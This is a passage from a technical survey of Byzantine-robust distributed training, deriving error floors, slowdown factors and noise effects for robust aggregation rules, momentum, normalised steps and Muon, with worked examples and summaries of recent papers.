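| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2,000 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3,000 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 6,000 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 1 | no guarantee | – | no guarantee |

The denominator $h-(1+B^2)f$ is zero at $B^2 = 3$, the breakdown point, where no algorithm can bound the error. For smaller $B^2$, no algorithm can improve on the floor by more than a factor of four. A loose coefficient matters more here than it did for a single aggregate. The published value is only eight times too high, but it gives no guarantee for any $B^2$ above 0.375.

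### Honest workers that reach the floor exactly

The floor is a worst case, and the error in the running example stays below it. Eight honest workers send $\theta-1$ and eight send $\theta+1$. If the four Byzantine workers send enormous positive numbers, the trimmed mean discards those and four copies of $\theta-1$. The remaining twelve values average $\theta+\frac13$, so the model stops at $\theta=-\frac13$, where the squared honest gradient is 1/9, a third of the floor.

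With a different set of honest workers, the error reaches the floor. Suppose twelve of them have the gradient $(\theta+1)/3$ and the other four have $3\theta-1$. The average is $\theta$, so the best model is $\theta=0$. The variance of the gradients is $(2\theta-1)^2/3$, which is at most $1+2\theta^2$. This gives $G^2=1$ and $B^2=2$, and the floor is 1.

If the four Byzantine workers copy the majority, the server receives sixteen copies of $(\theta+1)/3$ and four of $3\theta-1$. The trimmed mean discards the four largest and four smallest values, which removes the whole honest minority, and outputs $(\theta+1)/3$. Training stops at $\theta=-1$, the best model for the majority alone. The honest gradient there is −1, so its square is 1.

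The Byzantine workers in this example send messages identical to those of twelve honest workers, so no outlier test could catch them. Their effect is to remove the other four honest workers from the average, and leaving out those four causes the error floor.

Ruan and colleagues prove that the floor's dependence on κ and $B$ is correct up to a constant whenever $\kappa B^2<1$. Their proof constructs an aggregation rule that makes a large permitted error at every step, always in a direction that pushes training towards a skewed loss. The rule is artificial, so the result concerns only what κ-robustness alone can guarantee. A particular rule may do better, although the example above shows that the trimmed mean does not.

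Another test of the formula used a one-parameter problem and an aggregation rule whose squared error was exactly κ times the variance. The final error rose with $B^2$ for κ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and training worked over a smaller range of $B^2$ when κ was larger.

All the workers in that test were honest, so an error floor can occur without an attack. Suppose all twenty workers in the running example are honest and send the numbers that gave the limit on κ, sixteen zeros and four ones. A robust rule that prepares for four attackers still has to output 0. The true average is 1/5, so the squared error is 1/25, and the variance is 4/25. The ratio of squared error to variance is therefore 1/4, compared with 1/3 when four workers are Byzantine. Preparing for four attackers can thus produce three quarters of the worst-case ratio even when there are none. Ruan and colleagues saw a similar effect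 when they trained an image classifier with seventeen honest workers, very different local data and little gradient noise, and the robust rules ended visibly behind plain averaging.

### Two ways of adding workers

The number of honest workers $h$ appears only in the denominator of the floor, next to $f$, so the effect of adding workers depends on how many of the new ones are Byzantine. The table uses $G^2=1$ and $B^2=1$.

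| Workers n | Floor with f = 4 | Floor with f = 20% of n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.50 |

If the number of Byzantine workers stays at four, the floor falls roughly as $f/h$ once $h$ is much larger than $f$. Four attackers can displace at most about four honest workers, and losing four of 996 hardly changes the average. The floor falls faster in small systems, where going from 16 to 32 honest workers cuts it from 1/2 to 1/6.

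If the Byzantine fraction $p = f/n$ stays fixed, the floor is

$$\frac{p\,G^2}{1-(2+B^2)\,p},$$

and the size of the system drops out. Two hundred attackers among a thousand workers can displace the same share of honest workers as four among twenty. This separates the floor from ordinary sampling error, which averaging over more workers reduces, as the next section explains for gradient noise.

The floor falls as workers are added with $f$ fixed only if the aggregation rule is also good. Krum and the medians have a κ above 1/3 however many workers there are, so their guaranteed floor never goes below $G^2/3$.

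Adding honest workers lowers the error floor only if their data are not too different from the existing honest workers' data, because new workers can also raise $G$. Suppose sixteen more honest workers join the running example, eight with the gradient $\theta-3$ and eight with $\theta+3$. The variance of the honest gradients rises from 1 to 5. The best κ falls from 1/3 to 1/7, but the floor rises from 0.33 to 0.71.

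### Why training also slows down

If the honest loss satisfies the PL condition, the same one-step inequality gives a bound on the loss itself. PL replaces $\|\nabla_t\|^2$ with $2\mu$ times the gap between the current loss and the minimum $\mathcal{L}_H^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}_H^* \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-\kappa B^2)\Big)\big(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}_H^*\big) + \frac{\kappa G^2}{2L}.$$

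Each step shrinks the gap by a constant factor and then adds a constant amount. The added amounts form a geometric series, and after $T$ steps

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_T)-\mathcal{L}_H^* \;\le\; \frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)} + e^{-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-\kappa B^2)T}\,\Delta_0 .$$

The first term is the gradient floor divided by $2\mu$. This bound applies to the last model, so the server can output that model without guessing which step was best.

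The factor $1-\kappa B^2$ now appears in the exponent as well. With $L/\mu=100$, cutting the second term to a thousandth of $\Delta_0$ takes about 690 steps if $B=0$ and about 2,070 if $\kappa B^2=2/3$, the value for $B^2=2$ in the running example.

The PL constant $\mu$ also affects how many Byzantine workers the theorem allows. For convex local losses, the formula $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu-1$ gives $B^2=199$ when $L_{\max}/\mu = 100$. The condition $\kappa B^2<1$ then requires more than 800 honest workers to tolerate four Byzantine workers. The formula can be loose, so the real requirement may be much lower.

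Allouah and colleagues observed a slowdown when seven honest and three Byzantine workers trained a least-squares model, with one data point at each honest worker. They left open whether every robust algorithm must slow down.

A variant of the earlier example shows that the slowdown does occur for robust gradient descent. Let twelve honest workers have the gradient $\theta/3$ and four have $3\theta$. Then $\theta=0$ minimizes every honest worker's loss, so $G=0$, and the variance of the honest gradients is $\frac43\theta^2$, so $B^2=4/3$. Averaging the honest gradients would reach 0 in one step of size 1. If the Byzantine workers copy the majority, the trimmed mean outputs $\theta/3$, and each such step leaves two thirds of the distance to 0. The loss is therefore multiplied by 4/9 per step, exactly matching the bound.

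A larger step size helps only a little. A step of size 3 would undo this attack, but the Byzantine workers can also send very large numbers with the same sign as $\theta$, which raises the aggregate to $\frac{11}{9}\theta$. The model would overshoot to $-\frac83\theta$ and diverge. The best fixed step size against both attacks is 9/7, which still leaves 4/7 of the distance after each step.

A different algorithm could avoid the problem in this example. The local losses are parabolas, so two gradients from a worker determine its whole loss up to a constant. After two rounds the server could finish training by itself. Quadratic losses with $d$ parameters can take $d+1$ rounds, and this approach fails for general losses.

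*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) uses general optimisation theory to study convergence speed. It treats the aggregate as a gradient whose error has squared length at most $\zeta^2+\alpha\|\nabla_t\|^2$. The derivation above shows that robust aggregation satisfies this bound with $\zeta^2=\kappa G^2$ and $\alpha=\kappa B^2$, so any theorem about such inexact gradients also applies to learning with Byzantine workers. For example, Ajalloeian and Stich's theorem recovers the slowdown factor $1-\kappa B^2$.

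The same translation lets them use accelerated methods, which reuse information from earlier steps and need a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{L/\mu}$, compared with $L/\mu$ for gradient descent. Shi and colleagues had already accelerated robust training for $B=0$. Gaucher and colleagues allow a positive $B$ and, for strongly convex honest losses, reach a floor of the same order as robust gradient descent, provided that $B^2f/(h-f)$ is at most about $\sqrt{\mu/L}$.

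With $L/\mu=10{,}000$ and constants left out, this means about 100 steps instead of the 10,000 that gradient descent takes, provided that $\kappa B^2$ is at most about 0.01. Under that condition $1-\kappa B^2$ is at least about 0.99, so there was hardly any slowdown to remove. The result shows that training can be fast even when there is an error floor, but it does not cover the case where $\kappa B^2$ is close to 1.

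A second method in the paper assumes that the server has an easy-to-compute approximation of the honest loss, such as the loss of one trusted worker. The server does most of the optimisation on this approximation and uses the workers' gradients to correct it. The number of rounds depends on how similar the curvatures of the two losses are, and the error floor stays of the same order.

In tests with a linear classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 40 honest workers and one Byzantine worker, both methods were much faster than robust gradient descent. Every method stopped at a non-zero error. In further tests, the accelerated methods failed at smaller Byzantine fractions than the others, which fits their stricter condition.

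### Normalised steps

Training a neural network usually involves more than plain gradient steps. One common change is to divide the update by its length, so that every step moves the model by the same distance γ. For a smooth loss, the one-step inequality becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t+1}) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t) - \gamma\|\nabla_t\| + 2\gamma\|R_t-\nabla_t\| + \frac{\gamma^2L}{2}.$$

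Normalising makes progress at each step proportional to the gradient norm instead of its square, so summing over steps bounds the norm. With $B=0$, the aggregation error is at most $\sqrt\kappa\,G$, and the floor is $2\sqrt\kappa\,G$. Robust gradient descent has a floor of $\kappa G^2$ on the squared norm, which is $\sqrt\kappa\,G$ on the norm. Both floors on the norm are linear in $G$, but this proof gives a floor twice as large with normalisation.

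Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, use normalised steps for losses that are not smooth in the usual sense. Their condition on each honest loss is

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta')\| \;\le\; \Big(L_0+L_1\sup_{u}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(u)\|\Big)\|\theta-\theta'\| ,$$

where $u$ ranges over the line between the two models. The curvature may grow with the gradient, as it does for $\|\theta\|^4$. An ordinary gradient step on such a function can be far too long when the model is a long way from the minimum, and a normalised step cannot.

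In the Byz-NSGDM algorithm, honest workers send local momentum, so the contribution of gradient noise to the bound shrinks to zero as the number of steps $K$ grows. Assuming $B=0$, the smallest expected gradient norm after $K$ steps is at most a term of order $K^{-1/4}$ plus a floor of $4\kappa_1G$. The coefficient $\kappa_1$ is the largest ratio of an aggregation rule's error to the mean distance of the honest vectors from their average, both unsquared.

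Leaving out the squares has a large effect on how the floor depends on $h$. In the example of zeros and ones that gave the limit on κ, the rule misses the honest average by $f/h$, and the mean distance from that average is $2f(h-f)/h^2$. Hence

$$\kappa_1 \;\ge\; \frac{h}{2(h-f)},$$

which is more than 1/2 however many honest workers there are. The floor in this theorem is therefore always above $2G$, even with four attackers among a thousand workers. This comes from the definition of $\kappa_1$, since the squared definition gives $2\sqrt\kappa\,G$ for an ordinary smooth loss, and that does go to zero as $h$ grows.

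Bolatov and colleagues compared Byz-NSGDM with ordinary momentum on MNIST, with twenty workers, three of them Byzantine, and data sorted by digit. When the Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients, Byz-NSGDM reached 86% accuracy, while momentum reached 77–79% with a constant step size and 82% with a decreasing one. The methods performed about equally under two other attacks. On the function $\|\theta\|^4$ with ten parameters, Byz-NSGDM ended with gradients of length 6 to 7 × 10⁻⁶, about half as long as those of the best baseline.

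That second test does not show the floor. The honest workers' gradients differed by fixed shifts with a typical length of 0.1. For shifts of that size, the theorem allows a gradient of at least 0.24, and the measured gradients were more than ten thousand times smaller.

### Muon

Muon is an optimiser for neural networks that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It keeps a running average of the layer's gradients, called momentum, and sets all of that average's singular values to 1 so that the update is equally strong in every direction. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) has honest workers send their local momentum, aggregates what the workers send with a robust rule and applies the Muon step to the aggregate.

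Their theorem measures gradients by the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Let the mean distance between an honest gradient and the honest average be at most $G_1+B_1\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H\|$ in this norm. If $4\kappa_1B_1<1$, the average gradient norm has the floor

$$\frac{4\kappa_1G_1}{1-4\kappa_1B_1}.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ measures the rule's error relative to the mean distance between two honest vectors. The formula has the same structure as the floor of robust gradient descent. The numerator is a coefficient times the constant part of the differences, and the denominator is 1 minus a coefficient times the growing part. The floor is again linear in the differences because the theorem bounds an unsquared norm.

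Malinovsky and colleagues point out that this $\kappa_1$ cannot be small either, because it is at least 1/2 in the worst case. The condition therefore requires $B_1<1/2$, and the floor is at least $2G_1$. They also prove versions of the theorem that use squared distances. In practice, software only approximates the Muon step. If the approximation is off by at most $e$, the denominator falls to $1-e-4\kappa_1B_1$, and the floor rises.

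The next table gives each floor for the plain norm with four Byzantine workers, no growing part and a constant part of 1. For the last two methods, the numbers are the lowest the theorem allows for any aggregation rule.

| Method | Floor | n = 20 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradient descent | √κ G | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Normalised steps, squared definition of κ | 2√κ G | 1.15 | 0.13 |
| Byz-NSGDM | 4κ₁G | 2.67 | 2.01 |
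| Byzantine-robust Muon | 4κ₁G₁ | 2.50 | 2.01 |

Malinovsky and colleagues trained an image classifier with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Five of the 25 workers were Byzantine, and each honest worker held a very uneven mix of the ten classes. Every method used the same robust aggregation. Muon had the highest accuracy under all five attacks. Under the most damaging attack, it reached 74.0%, while the next best method reached 41.3%.

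Much of Muon's lead over a method that normalises each layer's update comes from faster training. Without an attack, Muon reached 88.6% after 500 rounds and the other method reached 50.8%. When both continued from the same trained model under a strong attack with reversed gradients, Muon ended at 85.0% and the other method at 82.4%.

The experiment most relevant to the floor varied how much the honest workers' data differed. With eight Byzantine workers out of 25, Muon's accuracy was 69.1% when the data were very different, 86.9% when they were moderately different and 90.1% when they were nearly alike. The paper presents this as consistent with a floor that depends on the differences, but not as a check of the theorem's constants.

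## How much do more honest workers reduce the effect of gradient noise?

In ordinary distributed training, adding workers reduces the noise from random batches. A single Byzantine worker removes about half of that benefit, and a fixed fraction of Byzantine workers removes nearly all of it.

### Averaging without Byzantine workers

Suppose that all workers are honest and hold the same data, and that the server simply averages their estimates. Worker $i$'s estimate misses the true gradient by a random error $\xi_i$ with a mean squared length of at most $\sigma^2$. The errors of different workers are independent, so their products average to zero and only the squares remain:

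$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac1h\sum_{i\in H}\xi_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{h^2}\sum_{i\in H}\mathbb{E}\,\|\xi_i\|^2 \le \frac{\sigma^2}{h}.$$

More honest workers reduce the effect of noise, so training takes fewer steps. The bound for gradient descent contains $2\Delta_0/(\gamma T)$, which decreases as the step size grows, and $\gamma L\sigma^2/h$, which increases. The best step size makes their sum $\sqrt{8\Delta_0L\sigma^2/(hT)}$. With $\Delta_0=10$, $L=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, bringing this sum down to 0.1 takes 32,000 steps with one honest worker and 2,000 with sixteen. Researchers call this proportional reduction linear speed-up, and it is a main reason to train on many machines.

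### What a robust rule does to the noise

The coefficient κ multiplies the variance of the honest vectors. Adding workers does not reduce this variance, because it measures how far a typical single vector lies from the average. When $h$ honest workers have identical data, the variance is about $(1-1/h)\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 4$, that is 3.75 for sixteen workers and 3.996 for a thousand.

In the running example, the squared error of the honest average is $\sigma^2/h=0.25$. The trimmed mean has $\kappa=1/3$, so its squared distance from that average can be up to $\kappa\sigma^2=1.33$.

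The error of the honest average has no preferred direction, so it cancels over many small training steps, but the rule's error can point the same way at every step. Suppose the honest loss is $\theta^2/2$, so the true gradient is $\theta$, and a random batch gives $\theta-1$ with probability 4/5 and $\theta+4$ with probability 1/5. This estimate is unbiased with variance 4. The four Byzantine workers always send $\theta-1$. In a typical step, about three of the sixteen honest workers send $\theta+4$, and the trimmed mean discards those values along with the other large ones.

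Averaged over all possible batches, the output is $\theta-0.87$. With small steps the model settles near $\theta=0.87$, where the squared honest gradient is 0.75, even though all honest workers have the same data. Adding workers while a fifth of them remain Byzantine makes this worse, because a very large system discards almost every gradient equal to $\theta+4$, and the squared gradient rises to 1.

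Some rules have this problem even without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues consider a skewed distribution with density $3/x^4$ for $x\ge1$, whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26. A server that takes the median is off by about 0.24 even with infinitely many honest workers. They also trained a digit classifier with 16 honest workers and batches of one image, on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before it. The median-based rules reached about 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because they ignored the gradients from the other digits. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit.

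Ruan and colleagues' error floor for training without momentum includes a $\kappa\sigma^2$ term, and they prove that it cannot be removed. In the simplest case of their construction, $B=0$, two honest workers have the same loss, and each adds $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to its gradient by a coin flip. When the coins agree, the two vectors are equal and a robust rule must output their common value. When the coins differ, the honest average equals the true gradient, but the variance is $\sigma^2$, so the definition of $\kappa$ permits an error of $\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma$. A rule that always makes this error in the same direction is off by $\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma/2$ on average, and training settles where the squared gradient is $\kappa\sigma^2/4$.

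### Why methods without memory fail

The limit that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for methods without memory applies to every rule that treats each step's messages as an unordered list, including Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean. Replacing the artificial rule in that construction with another rule of this kind therefore does not avoid the limit.

An example with 1,000 workers, up to 200 of them Byzantine, shows why. In the first case, the true gradient is 0.1, and each worker's batch gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. In the second case, the true gradient is 0, and the 800 honest workers always send 0. At each step, the Byzantine workers draw a random number from the distribution of the number of ones in the first case, and that many of them send 1. This number is usually near 100 and practically never exceeds 200.

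The server receives about 100 ones and 900 zeros in both cases. If it ignores who sent them, it cannot tell a gradient of 0.1 from a gradient of 0, so any answer is wrong by at least 0.05 in at least one case. Neither repeating the step nor adding workers at the same Byzantine fraction reduces this error.

For strongly convex losses, the theorem shows that the loss stays above its minimum by at least an amount of order $(f/n)\,\sigma^2/\mu$. It requires $f \ge 4(1+\log T)$, so that there are enough Byzantine workers to imitate the noise at all $T$ steps. With 200 Byzantine workers, this condition holds for any realistic training run, but with the running example's four it holds only for a single step, so the theorem is mainly relevant to large systems.

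Memory solves the problem because the two cases become easy to tell apart after a few dozen steps. When the gradient is 0.1, every worker occasionally sends a one, whereas 800 workers never do when it is 0.

The server's memory has to track individual workers. If the server only keeps a running average of its own aggregates, as momentum usually does, the theorem still applies because that average depends only on the unordered lists. Averaging the aggregates over time does not remove an error that always points in the same direction.

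### Averaging over time before aggregating

With local momentum, each honest worker averages its own gradients over time and sends the result:

$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t .$$

With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and so on. If the model did not change, the noise variance of $m_i^t$ would settle at $\sigma^2(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, which is $\sigma^2/19$ for β = 0.9. In the 1,000-worker example, averaging over many steps makes every worker send about 0.1 in the noisy case. In the quiet case, 800 workers send 0 and the Byzantine workers send about 0.5 on average, so the trimmed mean discards their values.

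To follow the noise through training, let $\Gamma_t$ be the variance of the honest workers' momentum vectors around their average. Ruan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Gamma_t \;\le\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\Gamma_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\big(G^2+B^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t-1})\|^2\big) + (1-\beta)^2\sigma^2 .$$

Take $B=0$. Once $\Gamma$ stops changing, the inequality gives

$$\Gamma \le G^2 + (1-\beta)\,\sigma^2 .$$

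Averaging over time multiplies the variance of the gradient noise by $1-\beta$, because the noise is drawn anew at every step. The differences between workers' data stay the same from step to step, so averaging does not reduce $G^2$. The robust rule then adds an error of at most $\kappa G^2 + \kappa(1-\beta)\sigma^2$.

It would seem best to push β as close to 1 as possible. But momentum contains gradients from earlier models, and the current model has moved on. The average gradient in the momentum is about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps old, so the lag grows with $\gamma L/(1-\beta)$. The proof keeps the lag under control by setting $1-\beta = 36\gamma L$. A smaller step size then permits longer averaging, and both noise terms become proportional to γ. Without constants and with $B=0$, the bound is

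$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\gamma T} + \gamma L\Big(\kappa+\frac1h\Big)\sigma^2 + \kappa G^2 .$$

The best step size turns the first two terms into a single one of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta_0\,(\kappa+1/h)}{T}},$$

which vanishes as training continues. Allouah and colleagues proved this for $B=0$ in *Fixing by Mixing*. Ruan and colleagues extended it to positive $B$, with a floor of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ and no $\sigma^2$ in it.

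Momentum improves the order of the bound, but the constants are large. With $\kappa=1/3$, $G^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, the proven floor without momentum approaches $\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)=5/3$ as the step size shrinks. With momentum, Allouah and colleagues prove a floor of $36\kappa G^2=12$, and Ruan and colleagues have a constant of 56 instead of 36. Even with the smaller constant, the proven floor is lower with momentum only if $\sigma^2$ is more than about 35 times $G^2$. The momentum theorem also requires $\kappa B^2<1/56$, while the one without momentum allows $\kappa B^2$ up to nearly 1.

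The size of the floor's constant depends on how the proof ties momentum to the step size. If γ shrinks faster than $1-\beta$, the lag disappears and the same calculation gives a floor that approaches $\kappa G^2$, but the noise decreases more slowly.

Momentum clearly helped in experiments. Ruan and colleagues repeated their test with seventeen honest workers, this time with similar data and batches of one image. Robust rules ended far behind plain averaging, but adding momentum brought them close to it. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25 workers, five of them Byzantine in most tests, and momentum generally improved every rule. The gain was largest against attacks that hide small, consistent errors within the honest workers' noise.

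### How many workers the honest ones are worth

Without Byzantine workers the noise term contains $1/h$, and with them it contains $\kappa+1/h$. The reciprocal of $\kappa+1/h$ is the number of workers that would give the same noise term if all workers were honest. With the best possible coefficient, $\kappa=f/(h-f)$, the sum in the running example is $1/3+1/16$, or about 0.40, so the sixteen honest workers reduce the noise about as much as 2.5 workers would without an attack.

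| Workers n | One Byzantine | Four Byzantine | 20% Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 49 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 199 | 3.0 |

With one Byzantine worker, κ is $1/(h-1)$, almost the same as $1/h$, so the noise term roughly doubles and the honest workers reduce noise only about as much as half as many would without an attacker. If $f$ stays fixed as the system grows, the $h$ honest workers reduce noise about as much as $h/(f+1)$ would without attackers. The speed-up is still linear in $h$, but each additional attacker makes it smaller.

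If the Byzantine fraction stays fixed, the speed-up is limited however many workers are added. It never exceeds 3 with 20% Byzantine workers, or 8 with 10%. When a third or more of the workers are Byzantine, κ is at least 1 and the bound is worse than for one honest worker training alone on the same data. In Allouah and colleagues' theorem, the constant in front of κ is six times the one in front of $1/h$. With these constants, the bound in the running example is already worse than a lone worker's.

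Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that Byzantine workers call for smaller steps and longer averaging, whereas practitioners often increase the step size as they add workers because the average becomes less noisy. With one attacker among many workers, the usual settings still work, up to a constant factor.

### Variance reduction and the number of gradients

Variance reduction corrects momentum's lag behind the model. In Karimireddy and colleagues' version, each worker evaluates its new batch at both the current and the previous model, then adds the difference between the two gradients to its old average. The squared gradient then falls as $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, so a thousand times as many steps reduce it by a factor of 100 instead of 32. The workers' contribution still enters through $\kappa+1/h$, up to constants. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (Gorbunov, Horváth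 and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to workers with finite data sets, who can occasionally compute an exact gradient.

How much could a better method save? Shi and colleagues count queries, where one query means that every honest worker computes one stochastic gradient. They ask how many queries a method needs to bring the plain gradient norm within ε of the floor. For non-convex losses the minimum is of order

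$$\frac{L\Delta_0\,\kappa\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4} + \frac{L\Delta_0\,\sigma^2}{h\,\varepsilon^4} + \frac{L\Delta_0}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the running example with ε = 0.1 and constants left out, the three terms are about 133,000, 25,000 and 1,000. Ten times as many workers with the same Byzantine fraction would cut the second term to 2,500 and leave the first unchanged.

A one-parameter problem explains why the largest term does not contain $h$. Training starts at a point where the gradient is $2\varepsilon$, and the server uses a rule that outputs 0 whenever the definition of κ allows it. After each worker has averaged $K$ gradients, the variance between workers is about $\sigma^2/K$. The rule may output 0 as long as $(2\varepsilon)^2 \le \kappa\sigma^2/K$, so the model cannot move until

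$$K > \frac{\kappa\,\sigma^2}{4\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ε = 0.1 that is about 33 gradients per worker, whether there are twenty workers or twenty thousand. The non-convex bound multiplies this number by the length of a chain of coordinates in its loss function, which a method can discover only one at a time and in order. The chain has about $1/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates, and discovering each one takes about $\kappa\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries.

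Local momentum already achieves the $1/\varepsilon^4$ dependence, apart from some extra terms. Variance reduction does better because it subtracts old gradients. Shi and colleagues' lower bound doesn't apply to it, since the bound covers only workers that add up gradients with non-negative weights.

For strongly convex losses, Shi and colleagues designed a method that combines larger batches with Nesterov acceleration, which computes each gradient a little ahead of the model in its direction of travel. The method restarts repeatedly and doubles the batch size each time. With $L/\mu=100$, each restart after the first takes 42 steps. Small batches are enough for the early steps because noise hardly matters far from the optimum, but it matters more as the model gets closer, so the later steps use large batches.

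The number of queries is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac L\mu}\,\log\frac1\varepsilon + \Big(\frac L\mu\Big)^{3/2}\Big(\kappa+\frac1h\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The paper describes this as optimal, and the method is optimal in its dependence on ε, κ and $h$. The best dependence on $L/\mu$ remains open, because the paper's lower bound lacks the factor $(L/\mu)^{3/2}$ in front of the noise and the proven floor is larger than the lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{L/\mu}$. With $L/\mu=100$, these gaps are factors of 1,000 and 10.

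### The Byzantine fraction or its square

An earlier result looks much more favourable. According to Shi and colleagues, Alistarh and colleagues (2018) proved that strongly convex training on identical data needs at least

$$\Big(\frac fn\Big)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

queries, up to constants, and their algorithm comes close to this. The bounds above have κ, roughly $f/n$, where this one has $(f/n)^2$. At a Byzantine fraction of 1% the difference is a factor of 100.

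The noise assumption is part of the explanation. Suppose Byzantine workers can hide or imitate a share $p$ of the honest gradients, and these gradients have size $a$ while all others are 0. Hiding or imitating them moves the average by $pa$, and the variance is about $pa^2$. If only the variance is limited to $\sigma^2$, then $a$ can be as large as $\sigma/\sqrt p$ and the squared shift is $p\sigma^2$. If every single error must be at most $\sigma$, the squared shift is at most about $p^2\sigma^2$. The difference comes from rare but very large honest gradients, which a server cannot tell from an attack.

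Alistarh and colleagues assume bounded gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that, under such an assumption, the server can limit each Byzantine worker's influence simply by shortening any vector longer than the known maximum to that length, which gives a squared error of order $(f/n)^2$. They consider the assumption unrealistic because it rules out even normally distributed noise.

If the noise is only assumed to have bounded variance, the squared shift stays proportional to $p$ rather than $p^2$, even when each worker averages its gradients over time. When each worker averages $N$ gradients, noise that is $N$ times rarer and $\sqrt N$ times larger has the same variance and gives a squared shift of $p\sigma^2/N$.

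The two bounds also apply to different rules. Alistarh and colleagues bound what the best rule can achieve. Shi and colleagues bound what a method can guarantee if it knows only its rule's κ, so they assume the worst rule with that coefficient. Such a rule may miss by κ times the variance however well behaved the noise is, as the coin-flip construction of Ruan and colleagues shows with noise that never exceeds σ in length.

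| What the theory assumes about noise | Best rule | Worst rule with coefficient κ |
|---|---|---|
| No error is longer than σ | (f/n)²σ² | κσ² |
| Only the variance has a limit, σ² | (f/n)σ² | κσ² |

Whether adding workers is worthwhile depends on this distinction. Ignoring constants, 1,000 workers of whom four are Byzantine reduce noise about as much as 980 honest ones under bounded noise, while the κ-based bound gives 199. With 200 Byzantine workers, the equivalents are 24 and 3. The attackers' effect starts to dominate at about $\sqrt n$ attackers under bounded noise, or 32 for 1,000 workers, but one attacker is enough under the variance assumption.

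### Noise without a finite variance

Gradient noise can have infinite variance, which makes $\kappa\sigma^2$ meaningless as a bound. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues) assumes only that the mean of $\|\xi\|^q$ is finite for some $q$ between 1 and 2, and assumes the same of the gradients themselves. A smaller $q$ allows more frequent extreme values. The paper's algorithms shorten long gradients or momentum vectors before aggregation and normalise the server's steps, so no single extreme value can move the model far.

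With high probability, the average plain gradient norm approaches a floor of order $\sqrt{f/n}\,G$ at a rate of

$$\Big(\frac{1/n+\sqrt{f/n}}{T}\Big)^{\frac{q-1}{3q-2}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The floor contains no noise, as with momentum under finite variance. The cost appears in the training time. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 16 times as many steps if $q=2$, 32 times as many if $q=1.5$ and 256 times as many if $q=1.2$.

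More workers help even less here. At $q=2$, the finite-variance result for momentum, stated for the plain norm, has the same exponent as this bound but contains $f/n$ instead of $\sqrt{f/n}$. With 1% Byzantine workers, $f/n$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{f/n}$ is 0.1. Tao and colleagues prove that their rate is optimal without Byzantine workers, but this doesn't settle whether the square root is necessary when some workers are Byzantine.

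Heavy-tailed noise can also make a robust rule useful without Byzantine workers. In that setting, Tao and colleagues saw sudden collapses in accuracy when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ordinary momentum. Nearest neighbour mixing followed by the geometric median largely prevented the collapses, since it also removes extreme honest gradients. Robust rules alone did not eliminate the effect of heavy tails, however. Even with mixing, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy under heavy-tailed noise, compared with 56.5% under light-tailed noise, and the trimmed mean and geometric median lost 7 to 8 percentage points.

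## Can any algorithm get below the floor?

Averaging over time removes gradient noise from the error floor but leaves $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, the part that comes from differences between the honest workers' data. This term limits what robust gradient descent and its variants guarantee. Even an algorithm that kept each worker's full history, asked for second derivatives or collected the raw data would have the same floor in the worst case, because some attacks can't be detected from any of this information.

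### An attacker that follows the protocol

In their paper on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the server cannot tell an attacker from an honest worker with unusual data. Suppose twenty hospitals train a model together, and one of them keeps sending gradients unlike the others'. The server should ignore that hospital if it is an attacker, but if it is honest and has unusual patients, its gradients carry information that no other hospital has.

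Observing workers for more steps does not get an algorithm below the floor, because an attacker can invent a data set once and then follow the protocol on it exactly. Its messages are then the same as those of an honest worker who holds that data, at every step and in reply to any question. Observing for longer does expose attackers who imitate gradient noise, because honest noise averages out over time and theirs does not.

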